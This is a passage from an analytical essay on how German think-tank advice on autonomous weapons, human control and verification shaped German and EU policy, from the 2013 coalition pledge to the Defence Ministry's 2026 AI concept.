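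The paper then applies this reasoning to MANTIS, a German air-defence gun that shoots down incoming munitions at short range. MANTIS is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition. It would probably also fit the expert group's working description. The chair explained on the closing day that this description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. Dahlmann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that in many contexts MANTIS is under sufficient human control, even in its mode without human intervention.

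That is hard to reconcile with Dickow's 2019 statement that control cannot end at activation. He cited MANTIS to show that calling a weapon "defensive" does not settle the matter, because such guns can operate in very different contexts. His possible minimum rule would also restrict a weapon that completes the targeting cycle by itself, as MANTIS appears to do in this mode.

The two positions are compatible if "without human intervention" means that nobody approves each shot but an operator still watches and can switch the gun off. iPRAW's interceptor example assumes this kind of supervision. The operator then controls when the gun is active but has little or no control over each shot, because there may be no time to stop it. This reading is consistent with Dickow's principle but not with his minimum rule, at least for weapons that fire only at munitions. If nobody were watching, the 2021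 conclusion would contradict both.

Limits on where and when the gun may fire do not solve this problem. iPRAW told the expert group that such "boxed autonomy" can help commanders contain harmful effects but does not make the weapon itself more predictable. Dahlmann and colleagues also do not say in which contexts MANTIS would fail their test. Without such cases, a government could declare almost any weapon sufficiently controlled in the circumstances where it uses that weapon.

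Verification is even harder. Inspectors could examine an interface or test a stop function, but a software update might alter either after they left. They could not observe whether an operator understood the situation during a particular attack. The armed forces might record what the screen showed and how long the operator had, but the state that fired would hold the records. The expert group's chair faced a similar problem in September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he reworded a passage of the draft because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The new wording required only that something "can be understood", which a state can demonstrate much more easily than actual understanding.

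Dahlmann and Dickow foresaw the difficulty and were unsure whether a binding agreement would include any verification. Dickow asked the German government to fund research on how to verify that people exercise control. According to the 2021 paper, Russia wants each state to work out the details itself. That would leave inspectors without a common standard even if they had access.

Humanitarian law has long included rules with this weakness. Proportionality also depends on context, and no inspector certifies it before an attack. Armed forces apply it through training and legal advice, and courts can examine violations afterwards. A duty of human control could work the same way, since it governs military decisions and does not limit the number or range of weapons. The security argument is harder to satisfy, because a government that slows its own weapons down for the sake of stability needs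 some assurance that its rival has done the same. A standard that nobody can check from outside does not provide that assurance.

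## The advice to Germany and what came of it

German governments had already said they wanted to ban autonomous weapons when SWP published its first paper on them. In their coalition agreement of 2013, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) promised to work for an international ban on fully automated weapons that exclude humans from the decision to use force. They also wanted international rules for unmanned systems that were less automated. SWP's researchers therefore mostly advised the government on how to pursue an aim it already had, and pressed it to explain what the aim meant.

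### From a declaration to two categories

The same parties renewed the pledge in 2018, this time calling the weapons "autonomous". They promised an international *Ächtung*, or outlawing, which Dahlmann and colleagues note need not mean a legally binding ban. The SPD, Greens and Free Democrats wrote the next pledge in 2021. Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call it the only real indication of a German position. The three parties promised to promote the outlawing of lethal autonomous weapons "completely beyond the control of humans". Read literally, this wording would not cover any weapon over which a person keeps even a little control.

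In Geneva, Germany took a gradual approach. In November 2017 it and France proposed that states issue a political declaration setting out principles such as human control and how to apply them. Foreign Minister Heiko Maas presented this as a first step towards a binding ban, but France had not agreed to a second step. Dahlmann and Dickow supported the declaration in 2019, with the reservations that it would leave many important decisions to individual states and might halt further negotiations. The government had adopted this policy more than a year before they endorsed it, and it was already in difficulty because the United States had rejected any political declaration within the CCW by the end of 2018.

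In 2021 Germany backed a French proposal to divide autonomous weapons into two categories. The two governments would ban fully autonomous weapons, which can select a target, start an attack without human intervention and also change their own strategic mission. They would regulate partially autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets within a framework that people have set. In July 2022 France and Germany submitted a paper along these lines with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden.

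The value of this proposal depends almost entirely on its rules for the second category. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues doubt that China really wants regulation, because China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can modify or expand its own mission. The Franco-German ban sets nearly the same condition, and few commanders would want a weapon that can do this. Unlike China, France and Germany also want rules for all weapons below that level, but if those rules were weak, their proposal would restrict little more than China's.

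Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues still advised Germany to adopt the distinction. They wanted it to cover non-lethal weapons too, since these can cause great suffering and the line between lethal and non-lethal is hard to draw.

### European money and a common position

Dahlmann and Dickow recommended that the EU not fund research that contributes directly or indirectly to autonomous weapons, and that it fund research on keeping such weapons under human control. The EU faced this choice with the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research and development. At the European Parliament's request, the first version of the fund's rules explicitly excluded autonomous weapons. The version of November 2018, which took account of the member governments' views, required only that funded projects not lead to weapons that violate international law. The Greens proposed that the German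 government get the exclusion restored, but the Bundestag rejected this in January 2019.

By March 2019 the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission had agreed on a compromise, which later became law. Under it, the fund does not support developing lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets "when carrying out strikes against humans".

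This proposal came closer to becoming binding law than any of SWP's others. The institute can claim little credit, however, because the European Parliament had started the dispute and the negotiators settled it in the month the English version of the study appeared. The clause is also narrower than the advice. A weapon that attacks vehicles or radar stations by itself could still be funded, and so could research that contributes only indirectly. Dahlmann and colleagues add that nobody had settled the criteria for deciding whether a project allows human control.

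Dahlmann and Dickow also recommended an EU common position that would demand human control at the Geneva talks and, ideally, propose what it should look like. At the time Austria wanted a comprehensive ban, while the United Kingdom, then still an EU member, opposed regulation. Dahlmann and Dickow hoped to start from the principle of human control, which France and Germany already shared.

Three years later, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues still found the member states divided. They argued that if the EU agreed, other countries might follow its standard, as had happened in cybersecurity. The EU could begin with joint weapons projects, since Germany and nine other member states were already developing an unmanned ground system under Estonian leadership.

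### Geneva or another forum

In 2021 Dahlmann and colleagues saw three options for Germany, because the United States, Russia and probably China would not accept binding rules:

- It could promote a treaty outside the CCW, but would then give up the chance to slow the arms race between those countries even a little.
- It could accept the stalemate, although the EU and NATO would still need a shared concept of human control for joint projects and operations.
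- It could keep the Geneva talks going with non-binding documents and more detailed guiding principles, and act as a mediator.

They leaned towards the third option, which they thought most likely to win concessions from the major powers.

Russia's boycott in 2022 changed the advice. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues expected states to declare the expert group a failure after its July session and urged Germany to prepare for other forums. NATO has no remit to regulate the weapons, but its members could settle their dispute over terms there. The researchers suggested that Germany adopt the Red Cross's newer phrase "human control and judgement", because the United States rejects "human control" alone. The EU could bring its members' positions closer. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority over individual states' objections, but they are not binding.

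The three researchers also thought that credible and lasting rules would need the support of all the major powers. That condition is hard to reconcile with moving the talks to another forum, because a vote in the General Assembly can show how isolated the opponents are but cannot replace their consent. A group of about 70 states around Austria used the Assembly to press for more substantial results in Geneva, as Dahlmann told the Bundestag's disarmament subcommittee in May 2023. In her view, they were also hinting that they might take the talks elsewhere.

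The campaign group Article 36 drew a more radical conclusion from the deadlock. *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) criticised Germany, Norway and the Netherlands for defending the convention as the only appropriate forum. The three countries and four others had asked the chair to put that claim into the July session's text. The United States did not support the wording, and the attempt took up half a day of a five-day meeting. Article 36 accused the three countries' diplomats of working against their own governments' political commitments, and wanted the three to join the states that already considered a legal instrument necessary. That July, while German diplomats were insisting on a single forum, SWP published its English-language advice to prepare for several.

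Later events partly support both views. The expert group survived, contrary to SWP's forecast, and agreed on a report in September 2026. But four years after Article 36's criticism, the CCW's members still have not decided whether the planned instrument will be binding. Willing states have gone outside the convention before, to adopt the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Dahlmann and Dickow concede that such a treaty can influence norms, but note that it does not legally bind states that stay out. It would therefore suit a government that mainly wants to establish a norm better than one worried about an arms race, because rivals could stay out and carry on as before.

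### The missing German definition

Most of the advice concerned Germany itself. Dahlmann and Dickow wanted the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry to write a joint document that defined the relevant terms, set a legal and political framework for autonomous functions in the Bundeswehr's weapons, and limited military research accordingly. They thought the Defence Ministry needed its own definition because it might one day use autonomous weapons, and pointed to the Pentagon's directive as an example. The Bundestag could then debate the document and endorse its principles in a resolution.

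Dickow turned this into five recommendations for the hearing of the Bundestag's disarmament subcommittee on 6 November 2019.

| Dickow's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| The Bundestag passes a resolution calling for human control and asks the government for national guidelines | Dahlmann was still suggesting that the Bundestag take a position in May 2023 |
| Germany presents these guidelines in Geneva as an example of best practice | The delegation described its idea of human control there in 2020, but had little national guidance to draw on |
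| The government expands research on human control, on interfaces and on verification | The Foreign Office was still funding iPRAW in 2022 |
| State-funded defence research has to follow the guidelines and humanitarian law | In 2023 companies still largely decided the human role in their weapons, according to Dahlmann |
| Germany submits its own draft framework, centred on human control, before the 2021 review conference | Germany joined a paper on human control with Austria, Brazil and others, and backed France's two categories |

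In 2021 Dahlmann and colleagues suggested that the Bundestag endorse a duty of human control, a more modest step than a ban. The duty seemed to have support across party lines, whereas a ban had failed to win a majority because several parties felt a definition was missing and did not want to restrict technology too early. They also wanted the government's AI strategy to cover military uses, and the Bundeswehr to explain how human control fits with fighting at machine speed, a dilemma that an army paper had already raised. They hoped the next coalition agreement would make human control a test for all future weapons.

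The coalition formed in 2021 instead promised again to outlaw autonomous weapons. In July 2022 Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote that Germany, unlike France, still had no national position. They suspected that the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry disagreed, and thought that Germany preferred to wait for its main partners. Waiting was a problem because Germany, France and Spain were developing a joint air combat system, FCAS, and by 2021 had not agreed on limits for its autonomous functions.

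The tone of the advice also changed in the 2022 paper. In 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow had acknowledged military advantages, above all the protection of soldiers, but found that the problems outweighed them. Russia had since invaded Ukraine, and Germany had created a €100 billion fund for the Bundeswehr. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wanted Germany's national position to include benefits such as speed, precision and the protection of troops, and a clear commitment to military research. They suggested that the rules could vary with the setting. In cities, a person might have to monitor the weapon and intervene if necessary, while human intervention would matter less for an autonomous submarine.

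They also proposed a passage on autonomous weapons in Germany's first National Security Strategy, which the government published in 2023. A month before the strategy appeared, Dahlmann told the subcommittee that national guidance still consisted essentially of two sentences in the coalition agreement. She asked again for a national concept of human control, and for a paper from the Bundeswehr on where it wanted autonomy and what people should do.

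### The 2026 AI concept

The Defence Ministry (BMVg)'s AI concept, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, took effect on 9 April 2026. It includes a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that the ministry coordinated with the Foreign Office. This is close in form to what the 2019 study recommended.

Under the ministry's definition, a lethal autonomous weapon must be intended primarily to use deadly force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own condition, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate and learn, without any human influence or control. A weapon that fails any of these conditions is excluded. Harpy is excluded because it attacks radar transmitters, and a gun that shoots at people but does not learn would be excluded too.

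Dahlmann and Dickow had advised against describing machines with words such as "decide" and argued that the human role matters more than technical features. The ministry's definition mentions human control only as something that must be entirely absent.

The narrow definition makes the government's support for a ban less demanding than it sounds. In its answer to a parliamentary question, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD that took office in 2025 still rejected fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and said it was working to prohibit them. It also said it wanted international rules for weapons with autonomous functions, and it described AI-supported weapons as necessary for Germany's defence. Under the ministry's concept, officials are to enable responsible use of AI and not restrict or delay it substantially.

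In September, Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen*, for the investigative outlet Correctiv, that under the new concept human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". A spokeswoman for the ministry told him that the decision to use force remains with humans, but that weapons may act by themselves in some cases. For example, a ship's defences could fight off missiles, drones or attack boats after a person had authorised them to. A weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers, without further human interaction. She did not specify which steps of the targeting cycle a person must always perform.

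The ship's defences largely fit the reasoning in SWP's 2021 paper, at least when they shoot at missiles on the open sea. Suppressive fire is harder to justify on that reasoning because it hits places where people are, possibly including civilians or surrendering soldiers. The weapon might still meet iPRAW's two requirements if a soldier has identified the position, ordered the fire and can stop it, but it would not if nobody watches after the order. The ministry's answer fits both cases, so it does not settle the question SWP had been asking since 2019.

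Eckert sees a shift from 2020, when the government told the Bundestag that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. The change is smaller than this comparison suggests, because in the same year, according to Dahlmann and colleagues, the German delegation in Geneva already held that constant physical control was not strictly necessary. Eckert reports that Germany recently took much the same position there. The suppressive fire example matters more, because it applies the principle to attacks on people.

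Without waiting for the concept, the Bundeswehr decided to buy loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area before diving into a target. Stenglin reported in *KI im Militär* that it still lacked a strategy for using AI when it made this decision. The government has defended AI-supported munitions of this type as essential to NATO's deterrence, but in its answer to the Bundestag it did not explain how much of the targeting cycle they complete on their own. Dahlmann had warned in 2023 that companies would make such design choices if the state did not.

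In November 2026 the government maintained that armed unmanned systems are subject to the same legal requirements as any other weapon, according to the Bundestag's news service in *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). This position agrees with existing humanitarian law but does not specify what an operator must know or be able to do. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, argues that human control still needs to be defined more precisely and that Germany should press hard for international rules. Criticism also came from within the governing coalition in December, when the SPD member of parliament Ralf Stegner demanded clearer rules for the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026).

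### How much the advice mattered

SWP's researchers had access to policymakers. The Foreign Office, which leads the German delegation in Geneva, funded iPRAW, and the Bundestag's subcommittee took evidence from Dickow in 2019 and from Dahlmann, by then at the IFSH, in 2023. Dickow told the subcommittee that some states had begun to refer to iPRAW's concept of human control in the Geneva debate. His remark is weak evidence without papers from the states concerned, because he coordinated iPRAW himself and named none of them.

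The German delegation's 2020 statement is somewhat better evidence. The delegation required operators to know enough about the weapon, the target's surroundings and how the two affect each other, which resembles iPRAW's demand that a person understand the situation. But the delegation wanted operators to be able to trust the weapon to act as intended, whereas iPRAW wants them to be able to intervene. The Red Cross had also published similar conditions by then, so the delegation could have taken the idea from either.

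In 2022 Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues recommended the phrase "human control and judgement". According to Eckert, the ministry's AI concept now commits Germany to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. The ministry probably took that expression from the expert group's drafts, which contained it, rather than from the 2022 recommendation.

The timing suggests that SWP did not prompt the larger decisions. The pledge to seek a ban came two years before MARA, and the Franco-German declaration came more than a year before the study that endorsed it. Other organisations also gave advice. The Bundestag's technology assessment office examined unmanned military platforms as early as 2011 and later studied autonomous weapons. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, published a task force's report in 2018, and Dahlmann and Dickow refer readers to that report for more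 ideas on the document they wanted from the Defence Ministry.

The SWP researchers and their successors asked for a German position in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023. Their repeated requests suggest that the advice carried little weight with the ministry. When the concept came, it departed from their advice on the definition, the point they had stressed most.

The question they raised is still open in parliament. In November 2026 the Bundestag's research service completed a paper for a member of parliament, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme*, on when a person's involvement amounts to effective control. Its criteria include understanding the system, being able to predict its behaviour, and having effective means to intervene. These overlap with iPRAW's two requirements, though by 2026 the Red Cross and many governments were using similar criteria.
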